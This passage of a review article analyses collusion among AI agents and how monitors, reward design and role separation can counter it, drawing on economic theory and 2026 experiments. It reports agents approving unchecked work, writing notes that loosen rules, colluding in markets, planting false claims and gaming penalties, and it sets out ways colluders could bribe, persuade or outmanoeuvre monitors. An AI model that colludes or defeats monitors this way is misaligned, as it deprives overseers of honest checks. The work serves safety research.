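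For language models, the effect of memory seems to depend on what happened in the rounds they remember. In the verification game, accepting is rewarded whatever the partner does, so the record fills up with rewarded acceptances. In games that reward betrayal, it may fill up with betrayals instead. An operator who limits agents' memory to the last few rounds could therefore break up a pair of lax reviewers but help a cartel, whose members would forget old betrayals.

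### Rule-bending or collusion

Reviewers in colluding pairs almost always rejected faulty work as soon as Cahyono told the pairs that complete logs could now be sent. Cahyono made one agent's work faulty for three episodes, and the reviewers approved it in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with no memory of colluding approved none of the faulty work.

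A reader could therefore fairly object that these agents were bending an impossible rule, not conspiring. Their partner's work was usually right, and rejecting all of it would have helped nobody. They also didn't cover for each other. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner's complete log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". Colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work in those episodes, yet all 60 answers were honest. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases.

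But the check fails whatever the agents intended. In the base-model runs in *PROVE* where the log couldn't be sent, 13% of the work was wrong, and the reviewers approved about four-fifths of that wrong work. A reviewer that rejected everything would be just as poor at telling good work from bad, but its principal would soon notice that something was wrong, whereas approval hides the problem. Cahyono takes a middle position, treating the first acceptances as a reasonable adaptation and their persistence after the reward has ended as the real concern.

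Because the agents did not conspire, an operator might be able to ask each reviewer what evidence it received instead of rewarding agents for betraying each other. But the evidence that reviewers answer honestly comes from ten histories of one model, and agents under stronger pressure might answer differently.

A wider channel also doesn't guarantee that agents will use it. When *PROVE* let untrained agents send complete logs from the start, reviewers received a full log in only half of cases, and 47.5% of all verdicts were acceptances without one. Some of those reviewers had received a nearly complete or reformatted log, but the figure was still 35% under a more lenient test.

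### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

The obvious correction is to keep rewarding right verdicts and add a penalty for approving faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns +1, a wrong one −1, and approving faulty work costs a further λ. Without the log, rejecting is then the better choice only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.87, λ has to be above 11, but it has to be above 36 at p = 0.95 and above 196 at p = 0.99. A penalty that works for current agents may therefore be too small for more capable ones.

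The training method in *PROVE* avoids this by tying the reward to the evidence. If the full log arrived, a right verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If it didn't arrive, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even when the work turns out to be right. Without the log, rejecting is therefore better than accepting at every value of p, and an agent can earn +1 only by obtaining the log and reading it correctly.

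This gives the reviewer a domain-specific metric, a measure of success that applies to only one role. The reviewer no longer gains by guessing that a competent partner has succeeded. The worker also needs its own metric, because the same model does both jobs. When the researchers rewarded only verdicts, messages and notes, task success after four rounds of training was 80.8%, and agents colluded in 25.0% of episodes. When they also rewarded correct work, task success was 86.7%, and agents colluded in 8.3% of episodes.

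After twelve rounds of training, Qwen3.6-27B colluded in 1.0% of episodes, down from 65.0%, with no detectable change in task success. The agents still saw the original game score and still received feedback that most of their rejections were wrong. After such feedback, they wrote a note loosening the rule 32% of the time, down from 78% before training. They acted on such a note in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%.

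Training one agent is enough to protect a pair from collusion. With an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner still did so in 69%. Collusion here requires both agents to accept, so the pair colluded in only 8.5% of episodes.

The main result comes from ten task sequences, or 100 episodes, in the environment the model was trained in. It held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit, but they did not test a different kind of rule. The method also needs an automatic way to confirm that the evidence arrived. This is easy for a log or a set of test results, but much harder when judging the evidence takes expertise.

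All three papers on this game are preprints. Both agents in the game always have the same job, so each reviewer is also a worker waiting for approval. If the jobs were split, a full-time reviewer rewarded for correct verdicts would still score higher by accepting blindly. But it would have no work for the other agent to approve in return. With the 10-point penalty, it would then score higher by rejecting, and the mutual benefit that could sustain collusion between two worker-reviewers would be gone.

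## Why separating roles can raise the cost of collusion

Separating roles means assigning proposing, executing, checking and approving to different agents, none of which can do another's job. A full-time reviewer submits no work for approval, so a worker that wants the reviewer to stay silent has to offer something else in return. Economists have studied such offers since the 1980s, in models with a principal, a supervisor and a worker.

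### Buying a supervisor's silence

Tirole set out the basic model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, final version published in 1986). The principal can't tell whether a job is easy or hard, so when it is easy, the worker can pretend it is hard, do less and collect the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the job is, which it can hide but not forge.

Suppose a worker gains 10 by pretending that an easy job was hard, and the supervisor has found proof that it was easy. If the supervisor earns a fixed salary, it gains nothing by reporting the proof, so the worker can buy its silence for very little. Economists call this secret agreement a side contract. The principal can prevent it by paying the supervisor more for the proof than the worker could pay to suppress it. If the worker can pass on the full 10, the reward has to exceed 10. But part of a secret payment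 is usually lost in disguising it. If each unit that reaches the supervisor costs the worker 1.5, the worker can deliver at most 10/1.5, or about 6.7, so a reward of 7 is enough.

No bribe changes hands under this contract, but the possibility of one still costs the principal money. Finding proof depends partly on luck, so a reward for proof makes the supervisor's pay uncertain, and Tirole's supervisor wants compensation for the risk. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract as a compromise between discouraging collusion and insuring the supervisor. The paper also uses this compromise to explain why secret payments are costly, which is an assumption in other models. The cost depends on the colluders' attitudes to risk and varies with the amount at stake, so a constant 1.5 is a simplification.

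A worker can also pay the supervisor in advance not to look, which can be much cheaper than paying it to suppress proof. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds such deals to Tirole's model. Suppose a supervisor earns 3 for reporting a breach, looking costs it 0.5, and it finds the breach half the time. Looking is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1, so it will agree not to look for slightly more than 1, though it would want 3 once it had the proof. If looking costs 0.1 and succeeds 90% of the time, the price of not looking rises to 2.6. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore advance deals if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Automated tests and complete logs may meet this condition, but a review that takes hours of reading probably doesn't.

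### When colluders keep secrets from each other

In Tirole's model, the worker and supervisor both know what there is to hide and what hiding it is worth. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) models agents who collude while each keeps private information from the other. The colluders then have the same problem as the principal, since each may gain by misstating what it would accept. Models of this kind use an imaginary third party to enforce the side contract, in place of the threats that would sustain it in a repeated game.

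Collusion can be harder when the worker doesn't know how much the monitor is paid to report. Suppose the principal pays the monitor either 3 or 6 for a report, with equal probability, and only the monitor knows which. A breach is worth 10 to the worker, and each unit it secretly pays the monitor costs it 1.5. Offering 6 always works, but costs 9 and leaves the worker 1. Offering 3 works half the time and costs 4.5 when it does, for an average gain of 2.75. The worker therefore offers 3, and half the breaches fail. If the principal instead paid a known 4.5, which is the same on average, the worker would succeed every time and keep 3.25.

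This assumes that the worker loses nothing when the monitor refuses. If the monitor reports the offer and that costs the worker more than 3.5, the worker is better off offering 6, and the breach succeeds every time. Punishing attempted bribes can therefore backfire if the worker can still afford the larger bribe. Raising the higher reward from 6 to 7 prevents this, because matching it would cost the worker 10.5. A penalty above 5.5 for a refused offer then deters the worker from offering any bribe.

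Secrecy can also help the principal by letting it compare different agents' reports. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, study agents whose private information is positively correlated. The principal can reach full efficiency if these agents can't collude, but even the best contract that guards against collusion loses some efficiency. Two AI monitors that read the same logs also have correlated information, so the principal can check their reports against each other, but the monitors can defeat this check by agreeing on what to report.

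### Dividing the supervisor's job

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999), splitting regulatory tasks among several regulators limits what each can gain by colluding with the firm they regulate. None of the regulators is benevolent, so the benefit doesn't depend on finding an honest one.

Suppose a firm has two hidden cost advantages and can make secret payments at no extra cost. Hiding both advantages is worth 10 to the firm, but hiding one is worth only 3 if the other becomes public. A single regulator with proof of both can demand up to 10 for its silence, so the principal has to offer it at least 10 to report. If two regulators each have proof of one advantage, neither knows whether the other will report. A regulator that wants to be sure the firm accepts can demand only 3, because the other advantage may come out anyway. The principal can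 then get both reports for a little over 3 each, or about 6 in total.

The result in the 1999 paper holds only when regulators make such "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. In the example, a regulator willing to risk refusal might demand up to 7, the value of hiding the second advantage if the first stays hidden. The principal's saving could then disappear. The saving also depends on the two secrets being worth more together than separately. If each were worth 5 regardless of the other, one regulator could demand 10 and two could demand 5 each, so splitting the job would save nothing.

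Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that splitting regulation between two regulators reduces the profit a firm can earn from its private information, but also makes production less efficient.

### What separation makes more expensive

A specialised monitor is an agent or program whose only task is to check one kind of action or output. Suppose a breach is worth 10 to a worker, any monitor that sees it can stop it by reporting, and each earns 3 for doing so. Every unit paid secretly again costs 1.5. Silencing one monitor costs the worker 4.5 and leaves it 5.5. Silencing two costs 9 and leaves it 1. Silencing three costs 13.5, which is more than the breach is worth. If G is the worker's gain, R the reward for reporting and k the cost of each unit paid, then n monitors make the breach unprofitable when

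nkR > G.

Separating roles can make collusion harder in four ways. More parties must be compensated, each knows less about what the others would accept, they have no common measure of the gain to be divided, and they find it harder to observe betrayal.

Specialised monitors give a colluding worker more parties to bribe, but they require a bribe only if they are scored on domain-specific metrics. In the example, each monitor must be paid 3 to stay silent because its metric rewards reports. If its score instead depended on how many tasks the team finished, reporting might even lower that score, and the worker could silence the monitor without a bribe. Adding more such monitors wouldn't help, because the total bribe would still be n × k × 0 = 0.

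Using different metrics can also leave the worker unsure what offer a monitor would accept. A worker that knows its own scoring rule can work out what an identically scored partner would accept, but it may have to guess for a monitor with a different rule. This only helps if the principal keeps the monitor's rule out of shared prompts and logs. Adding monitors makes it less certain that all of them will accept. If each of three monitors has an independent one-half chance of accepting an offer, all three accept only one time in eight.

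Colluding agents scored on different metrics may also have no common unit in which to split the gain. Two sellers can divide their profit in money, but a coding agent that earns points for finished tasks can't hand them to a security monitor that earns points for confirmed flaws. The two may still be able to trade favours. For example, the coding agent could plant a few obvious flaws for the monitor to find, in return for the monitor's silence about a serious one. The coding agent might lose very little by doing this, while the monitor might gain a lot.

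Whether colluders can observe betrayal depends mainly on how the monitors work. If each monitor sees one domain and reports privately, the others can't tell whether a breach failed because one of them reported it or for some other reason. Metrics matter less, although a score that the others can see could reveal who reported. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) examines a similar problem among firms that can't see each other's secret price cuts and have to infer them from their own sales. Such firms can compare their observations if they communicate, which is a reason to keep monitors from talking to one another.

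Poor observation makes collusion harder but doesn't rule it out. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel can enforce an agreement even if it observes none of its members' prices, sales or costs.

### Why specialisation can leave local collusion cheap

The worker in the example has to pay three monitors only because all three can see the breach. Suppose instead that one monitor checks security, another spending, and a third access to personal data. If the worker wants to leak personal data, and only the data monitor would recognise the leak, the worker needs to pay only that monitor 4.5 to stay silent and keeps 5.5.

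A plan that breaks the rules in all three domains still costs 13.5, so specialisation makes a system-wide coalition more expensive than a local one. But this deters the worker only if the whole plan is worth less than 13.5. Three separate breaches worth 10 each, such as leaks or thefts, would bring in 30 and leave the worker with 16.5 after costs. Specialisation is most useful against a breach that yields a single gain but has to pass through several domains, such as an unauthorised purchase that also requires new access rights.

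Colluders have more parties to pay when monitors overlap, meaning that several can see the same breach. To protect every domain at a reward of 3, all three monitors would have to check all three domains. That takes nine checks instead of three, and the monitors would no longer be specialised. The principal could instead keep one monitor per domain and raise each monitor's reward to 7, since silencing one would then cost 10.5. Large rewards are safest when monitors can't forge proof, as in Tirole's model. If they can, large rewards also encourage false reports.

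Overlap lets the principal pay less by promising 3 only to the first of the three monitors to report. The worker would still have to pay all three, because any of them could be first. But a monitor has less reason to look if another may report first.

Overlap also works only if each monitor can stop the breach alone. If the worker needs approval from two of the three, it pays 9 and keeps 1. If one approval is enough, it pays 4.5, and extra monitors may even help the worker by giving it more chances to find one that accepts.

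Regulatory hearings are a human form of overlap. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) analyses a setting in which a regulator may come to identify with the industry, and a hearing lets advocacy groups challenge the regulator's proposed rule. How much the hearing helps depends on how effective the groups are as watchdogs and how much collusion wastes. The groups examine the same decision as the regulator, whereas a second regulator with a different remit might never see it.

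### A supervisor that shares the team's reward

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies the economics of supervision directly to AI. In his model, a principal employs n identical workers and sees only a noisy measure y of their total effort. Each worker receives a fixed amount plus b for every unit of y. A supervisor receives a fixed amount plus β for every unit, and can spend resources m to make the measure more precise. If G(n) describes how quickly the measure gets noisier as the team grows, the variance of y is

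G(n)σ²/m.

Monitoring doesn't raise the supervisor's average reward, but it makes the reward steadier. The supervisor monitors because it dislikes uncertainty. Ray suggests that an AI agent might have a practical reason for this, since a very low payoff could exhaust its budget and shut it down. The principal sets the supervisor's share at

β = b√(n/2).

Ray's main finding is that the principal should respond to a noisier environment mostly by changing the team's size, not the workers' rewards. If G(n) grows with the square of n, doubling σ cuts the best team size to a quarter and leaves b unchanged. The principal also halves β, because a smaller team needs less supervision. For the same reason, more risk-averse agents end up with less monitoring. Ray treats risk aversion as a stand-in for a preference for safety.

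The model contains no collusion or side payments. The supervisor can measure output more or less precisely, but it can't falsify the result. If it could, the reward scheme would encourage it to do so. With eight workers and b = 0.5, β is 1, so every unit of output that the supervisor invented would bring it 1 and each worker 0.5. They would all gain without any bribes because their rewards depend on the same metric, even though their roles are separate. A supervisor that might falsify results needs its own metric, such as how closely its measurements match later spot checks. Ray's advice to shrink teams also doesn't consider that a smaller team has fewer members who might report a coalition, which may be a drawback.

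### Applying human anti-collusion rules to AI agents

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups and propose an AI equivalent for each. The last column of the table restates the problems they raise as conditions each measure has to meet.

| Human measure | Proposed AI equivalent | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower scores, fewer tools, exclusion | The penalty follows the agent and changes its behaviour |
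| Leniency and whistleblowing | Rewards for early reports, dedicated whistleblower agents | Agents recognise collusion and can prove it |
| Monitoring and auditing | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits | Auditors can tell coordination from the effects of shared training |
| Market design | Limited messages, different views of the data, changing pseudonyms | Agents can't signal in other ways |
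| Governance | Independent oversight, rotation, human power to shut agents down | Overseers don't join the coalition |

Two of the proposals resemble a specialised monitor with its own metric. A "shadow agent" watches other agents' messages and prices, takes no part in their task, and earns a reward only for detecting hidden coordination. Its human counterpart is a probity adviser, who sits in only to observe while officials evaluate bids for a construction project. Idowu and colleagues also want to separate oversight from development, so that the team training agents to perform well doesn't control the thresholds for detecting collusion.

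A "peer agent", by contrast, does its ordinary work and earns a bounty for reporting others. It may know more about that work than an outsider, but the extra task can distract it, and colluding agents may retaliate by excluding it from later deals. Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee that addresses retaliation in price collusion. The first seller to abandon a collusive price gets a revenue guarantee, which pays out only if the others punish it by cutting their own prices. In theory, the promise alone makes sellers race to be first, so the guarantee never pays out. A principal could similarly promise to restore any score a monitor loses to retaliation for a report.

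The proposals can also work against each other. Restricting messages makes a side contract harder to negotiate, but it may prevent an agent from reporting one. Giving each agent a different view of the system hides betrayals from the coalition while scattering the evidence an auditor needs. Automated overseers add parties a coalition must bribe, but they can be corrupted, so they need supervision too. Idowu and colleagues ran no experiments, and they note that the best combination of measures remains unknown.

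### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The three-monitor example depends heavily on payments being wasteful. Payments between people may be wasteful because people have to hide the money and worry about getting caught, but AI agents are more likely to trade favours. If a favour is worth more to the recipient than the giver loses by doing it, k falls below 1. In the next table, the gain is still 10 and the reward for reporting is still 3.

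| Cost to the worker of giving one unit (k) | Cost of silencing one monitor | Monitors needed to deter the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 34 |

In the verification game that Shi and colleagues studied, approving unchecked work raised both agents' scores without any payment. This is worse for the principal than any case in this table. In such cases, changing the metric is likely to help more than adding monitors.

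AI agents can also communicate much more easily than the older theory assumed. A French summary of the 1997 paper by Laffont and Martimort explains that economists could justify ignoring collusion if communication within an organisation was very expensive. That assumption is hard to defend for agents that can exchange thousands of messages in a short time. An operator can restrict their channels but must then enforce the restriction, and agents may still signal through the timing or order of their actions.

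Fear of punishment is a less safe assumption for AI agents than for people. The pairs in Cahyono's study mostly kept colluding after an unexplained penalty. Offering leniency for confession is also harder, because an agent that has drifted into collusion may not recognise that it has anything to confess. The theory requires agents' behaviour to respond to rewards and penalties, whether or not they feel fear. *PROVE* showed that training can produce such a response in one setting, where reviewers rewarded for obtaining the evidence almost stopped accepting work without it.

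The theory also assumes that each monitor decides separately and has its own private information, which may not hold for monitors that run on the same model. A worker that also runs on that model could test an offer on another copy before making it, which would weaken the principal's advantage from keeping prices secret. An argument that persuades one monitor to stay silent may persuade them all, and the worker might then not have to pay any of them. The monitors may also miss the same breaches. Three monitors that each overlook 20% of breaches will together overlook 0.8% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if their mistakes are identical.

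## Monitors, metrics and role separation tested on AI agents

The economic case for separate roles assumes that AI agents behave differently when someone monitors and penalises them. Experiments from 2026 suggest that they often do, but their response depends heavily on the model.

### A written ban and enforced rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with automatic enforcement. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products and repeatedly chose how much of each to produce. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The firms could not message each other, and each was prompted to maximise its own long-run profit.

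Firms in this market collude through market division, in which each largely leaves one product to the other. The setup follows a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a product's price was $100 minus half the number of units produced. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. The price is $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

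Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how much more the firms specialised and dominated a product's sales than they would at the competitive equilibrium. They then placed each run in one of five tiers, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, the prompt included a notice that banned market division and warned that the firms might be monitored. In the third, one program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, and another issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and eventually suspensions. Each firm also received a notice every round with its status, penalties and advice on how to regain good standing.

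The table gives the average tier over 15 runs per cell.

| Firms | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and the GPT-5 Mini pair did worse with it. Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six combinations. The share of severe cases was 50% without rules, 44% with the ban and 6% with enforcement.

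The fines were large compared with what a firm could gain. Full market division brings a firm about $356 more per round than competition. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 takes $630, which cancels that gain if the fine applies in at least 57% of rounds. A 100% fine needs to apply in only 20%. Even so, the firms often broke the rules. The programs took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total.

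The experiment doesn't show that the fines caused the improvement, because the notices also included advice to diversify production. A firm that followed this advice would land in a lower tier even if it ignored the fines. Largely the same measures triggered penalties and determined the tiers, so the notices effectively gave firms instructions for doing well on the test. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would help separate the two effects.

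It is also unclear whether the firms without rules harmed their customers. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, firms often settled on about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. This counts as severe market division, but it puts 85 units of each product on the market, compared with 73 under competition, which lowers the price to $57.50. In the newer experiment, the two firms without rules together earned an average of $79,829 per run, which is what competing firms would earn in about 28 rounds. If those runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the firms earned far less than they would have by competing.

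*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains why outcomes alone can't establish collusion. A high price doesn't show whether a seller would punish a rival that undercut it. Two firms may also specialise without either being ready to punish the other for entering its market. The results therefore give good evidence that the enforced rules reduced market division, but weaker evidence that they broke up collusion.

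The experiment separates detection from enforcement, but fixed programs do both jobs. These programs earn nothing, so the firms have nobody to bribe. The experiment therefore tests an incorruptible enforcer and leaves open whether dividing those jobs among AI agents would make collusion more expensive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention separation of powers only as future work.

### Logging, revision and veto

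Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared three kinds of oversight in a market with two language-model sellers. Under passive logging, the regulator only recorded decisions. Under revision, an agent got one chance to change its price. Under veto, the regulator could reject the price.

The best method depended on the model. Veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, while revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under every method. An operator who tests only one model could therefore choose the wrong method for another, and might have to test again after each upgrade.

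Anto and Vazquez trace these differences to how each agent treated the regulator's price cap in its notes. GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a limit to stay just under, DeepSeek as a target to overshoot, and Claude as a feature of the market it had discovered. GPT-5.4 mini responded as one would expect of a seller that wants high prices but must avoid a veto. A cap above the competitive price may even help sellers coordinate, by giving them an obvious price to choose.

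The agents also produced three records that an auditor could read: private notes, a public justification for each price, and a structured flag disclosing their own conduct. The public justifications sometimes hid strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, though the notes didn't always make the strategy clear either. The flag was the clearest of the three, but none reliably showed how an agent had interpreted the rule.

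Accurate stated reasoning may not reveal collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared pricing agents' stated reasons with the factors that drove their prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's stated reasons matched its behaviour best of all the models tested, yet it kept prices above the competitive level. A monitor that only checks whether agents describe their reasoning honestly would have passed it. To catch this kind of pricing, a monitor must also measure the result, such as the gap between the price charged and the competitive price, though such measures have limits.

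### Measuring collusion by what the team loses

*Colosseum* measures collusion by how much worse a team does when some members coordinate against its shared objective. It uses tasks where the researchers can calculate the team's total reward for any combination of choices.

Suppose agents A, B and C each pick one of four software tickets. The table shows how much each ticket is worth depending on which agent does it. Agents that pick the same ticket earn nothing.

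| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The team does best if C takes ticket 1, B takes ticket 2 and A takes ticket 3, for a total of 16. Suppose instead that each agent cares about its own credit, and A and B privately agree that A will take ticket 1. They falsely tell C that ticket 3 is no longer available, so C takes ticket 4. The total falls to 5 + 5 + 1 = 11.

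If F is the team's total reward, x* the best set of choices and x the actual one, the loss is

F(x*) − F(x) = 16 − 11 = 5.

A coalition counts as collusive if its choices cause a loss of at least a chosen amount Δ. The loss can be measured against the best possible result or, since that may be out of reach in practice, against the same team's performance without collusion.

A second measure, the *coalition advantage*, shows who bears the loss. It is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's, where an agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. C earned 1 but could have earned 4 from ticket 3, so its regret is 3. A and B have zero regret, so the coalition advantage is 3.

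This second measure can miss collusion. If C had ignored the lie and taken ticket 3, the team would have scored 14 and still lost 2. But C would have made the best choice A and B had left it, so the coalition advantage would have been zero. An operator therefore also needs the total loss.

### Planning to collude without doing it

*Colosseum* gave two members of a team a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those from the same tasks without the channel. Across 19 models, the AI judge's collusion score for the agents' messages rose by an average of 0.51 on a 0-to-5 scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real change. The advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

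When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage increased for 15 models. Even then, agents often planned in their messages to collude but chose actions that didn't carry out the plan. *Colosseum* calls this "collusion on paper". In one follow-up, colluding agents that ran on Kimi-K2 chose before the rest of the team. This barely helped them because they still overlooked better options.

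A higher judge score doesn't necessarily mean that agents planned anything harmful. *Colosseum* gives an example of unprompted collusion in which an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. That could easily be normal cooperation. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication.

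In a larger test of one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 random seeds, the private channel did change the agents' actions, raising the coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). This result is exploratory because the researchers selected the model after it had already shown a large effect.

A monitor that reads only messages may report many plans that the agents never carry out, while one that tracks only actions may detect a plan too late to prevent it. *Colosseum* found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly.

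Restricting who can talk to whom can prevent honest agents from checking what they hear. In a meeting-scheduling task, hostile agents spread false claims that certain colleagues were unavailable. When each hostile agent lied about a different colleague, honest agents often rejected the claims in networks where any two agents were at most two links apart, because they could check with their neighbours. When several hostile agents repeated the same lie about one colleague, belief in it rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it.

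### When one role has more power

*Colosseum* comes closest to testing separate roles, using a simulated hospital system. Department agents schedule patients, and a provisioner controls a shared stock of supplies and can move it between hospitals. The paper compares coalitions that include the provisioner with coalitions of departments alone.

In one test, the coalition was prompted to reduce the whole system's reward, no matter how much this hurt its own members. Without sabotage, the overall loss was roughly 0.04 to 0.09, where 0 is the best possible result. Coalitions that included the provisioner raised it to between 0.16 and 0.30. With department coalitions, the loss was 0.13 to 0.20 when they ran on GPT models and 0.07 when they ran on Kimi-K2.

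The provisioner also helped coalitions that tried to benefit secretly without reducing the system's total reward. Members of these coalitions had an average regret of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for department coalitions, so they came much closer to the best they could have done for themselves.

Separating roles limited what the departments could do alone, but it also made the provisioner a valuable recruit. If the provisioner earns no more for honesty than any other agent, a coalition can gain much more power by recruiting it than by recruiting another agent for the same side payment. *Colosseum* recommends stricter access controls or independent checks for agents like the provisioner.

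The experiment can't show whether a different division of roles would have worked better, because the researchers changed which agents belonged to the coalition but never split the provisioner's powers among several agents.

### Deposits and rewards for reporting

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying agents to betray their coalitions. It focuses mainly on robots and other agents that act in the physical world, where collusion may be hard to tell from ordinary error. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins the system, and a coalition member that reports the others with valid evidence receives their deposits.

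Suppose n colluders take over all M tasks in the system, share them equally and earn a profit u on each. Every colluder then earns Mu/n. If the deposit is D, a reporter receives (n − 1)D, so reporting pays more than colluding if

D > Mu / [n(n − 1)].

With 20 tasks worth 10 each, two colluders would each earn 100, and the deposit would have to exceed 100. Five colluders would each earn 40, but a deposit above 10 would be enough because the reporter collects the other four's deposits. A pair is the hardest coalition to break up, so Liu and colleagues set the general requirement for that case, a deposit of at least Mu/2.

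This design also avoids a problem with a fixed bounty in the reporting game, where two agents could stage a report and share the proceeds. Here the reporter's reward comes from its partner's deposit, so a staged report earns the pair nothing in total.

### How a coalition can respond

A coalition can deter reporting by demanding collateral from its members. Suppose four colluders have each paid the system a deposit of 1,000, so a reporter would receive 3,000. If each member also gives the coalition more than 3,000 in collateral, to be forfeited if it reports, a member that reports loses more than it gains. An agent that refuses to provide collateral can't join.

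Liu and colleagues respond by keeping reporters anonymous. A reporter uses a *ring signature*, which proves that someone in a group signed a message without revealing who. The reporter also receives its reward at a one-time address. The coalition then doesn't know whose collateral to take. In their ten-agent simulation, they put the chance of identifying the reporter at 10%.

The real chance may be much higher, because the other colluders know that they themselves didn't report. If only members have the evidence, each member that didn't report has four suspects in a coalition of five and only one in a coalition of two. Anonymity is therefore weakest for pairs, which are already the hardest coalitions to break up.

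A coalition could also agree that everyone loses their collateral after any successful report. An automatic contract could apply this rule without identifying the reporter, and if the members couldn't change the contract, they couldn't cancel the punishment later. The principal would then have to offer a reporter a reward larger than the collateral plus the lost gains from collusion.

### False accusations

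Rewards for reporting also give agents a reason to accuse honest colleagues. Liu and colleagues require a reporter to put down a second deposit of the same size D, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the report. Suppose an agent falsely accuses m others and the manager wrongly accepts the report with probability ε. Its expected gain is

εmD − (1 − ε)D = D[ε(m + 1) − 1].

A false report is unprofitable on average only if the manager accepts a fraction ε of false reports that is below 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of agents accused. The limit is half for one agent and 10% for nine. Raising the deposit D doesn't change this limit, because it scales the possible reward and the possible loss by the same factor, although Liu and colleagues argue that a sufficiently large deposit deters false accusations. The manager would have to reduce its error rate or require a separate deposit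 for each agent accused.

Honest reporters also risk losing their deposits. Agents earn a reward only if they report before the collusion starts to cause damage, which prevents them from profiting from both the collusion and the report. The manager then watches whether the accused do what the report predicted. If the colluders find out and stop in time, the report looks false and the reporter loses its deposit. Liu and colleagues expect the coalition's own collateral to discourage members from withdrawing, but this doesn't protect the reporter if the coalition uses no collateral or agrees to postpone the plan.

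### How agents responded to the deposits

Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents that chose tasks from a shared pool, with two to five of them colluding. When two colluders physically blocked the others, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.5% to 62.3%. It returned to 70.5% when one colluder reported. Every run in this last condition had exactly one valid report, so the simulation doesn't measure how often an agent would choose to make one.

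Other tests varied the deposit and measured how many agents colluded. With the models' sampling randomness set to zero, all the agents colluded when there was no deposit. Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. The models had also responded differently to the three kinds of oversight.

Removing parts of the design also increased collusion. With a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85% when reporters were no longer anonymous. With a deposit of 500, GPT's rate rose from 53% to 67% when the reward for reporting was removed. For DeepSeek, raising the deposit without offering a reward eventually stopped reducing collusion, and 53% of agents still colluded at a deposit of 4,000. Penalties alone were therefore less reliable than penalties combined with rewards.

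In the simulation, the deposit of 1,000 was far below what the theory requires. With 1,000 tasks, each worth 100 before costs, it would meet the general requirement only if an agent's profit was at most 2 per task. That requirement assumes two colluders take over every task, so a smaller deposit may often work. But the simulation doesn't confirm the theoretical guarantee, and the models that kept colluding at this deposit weren't necessarily acting against their interests.

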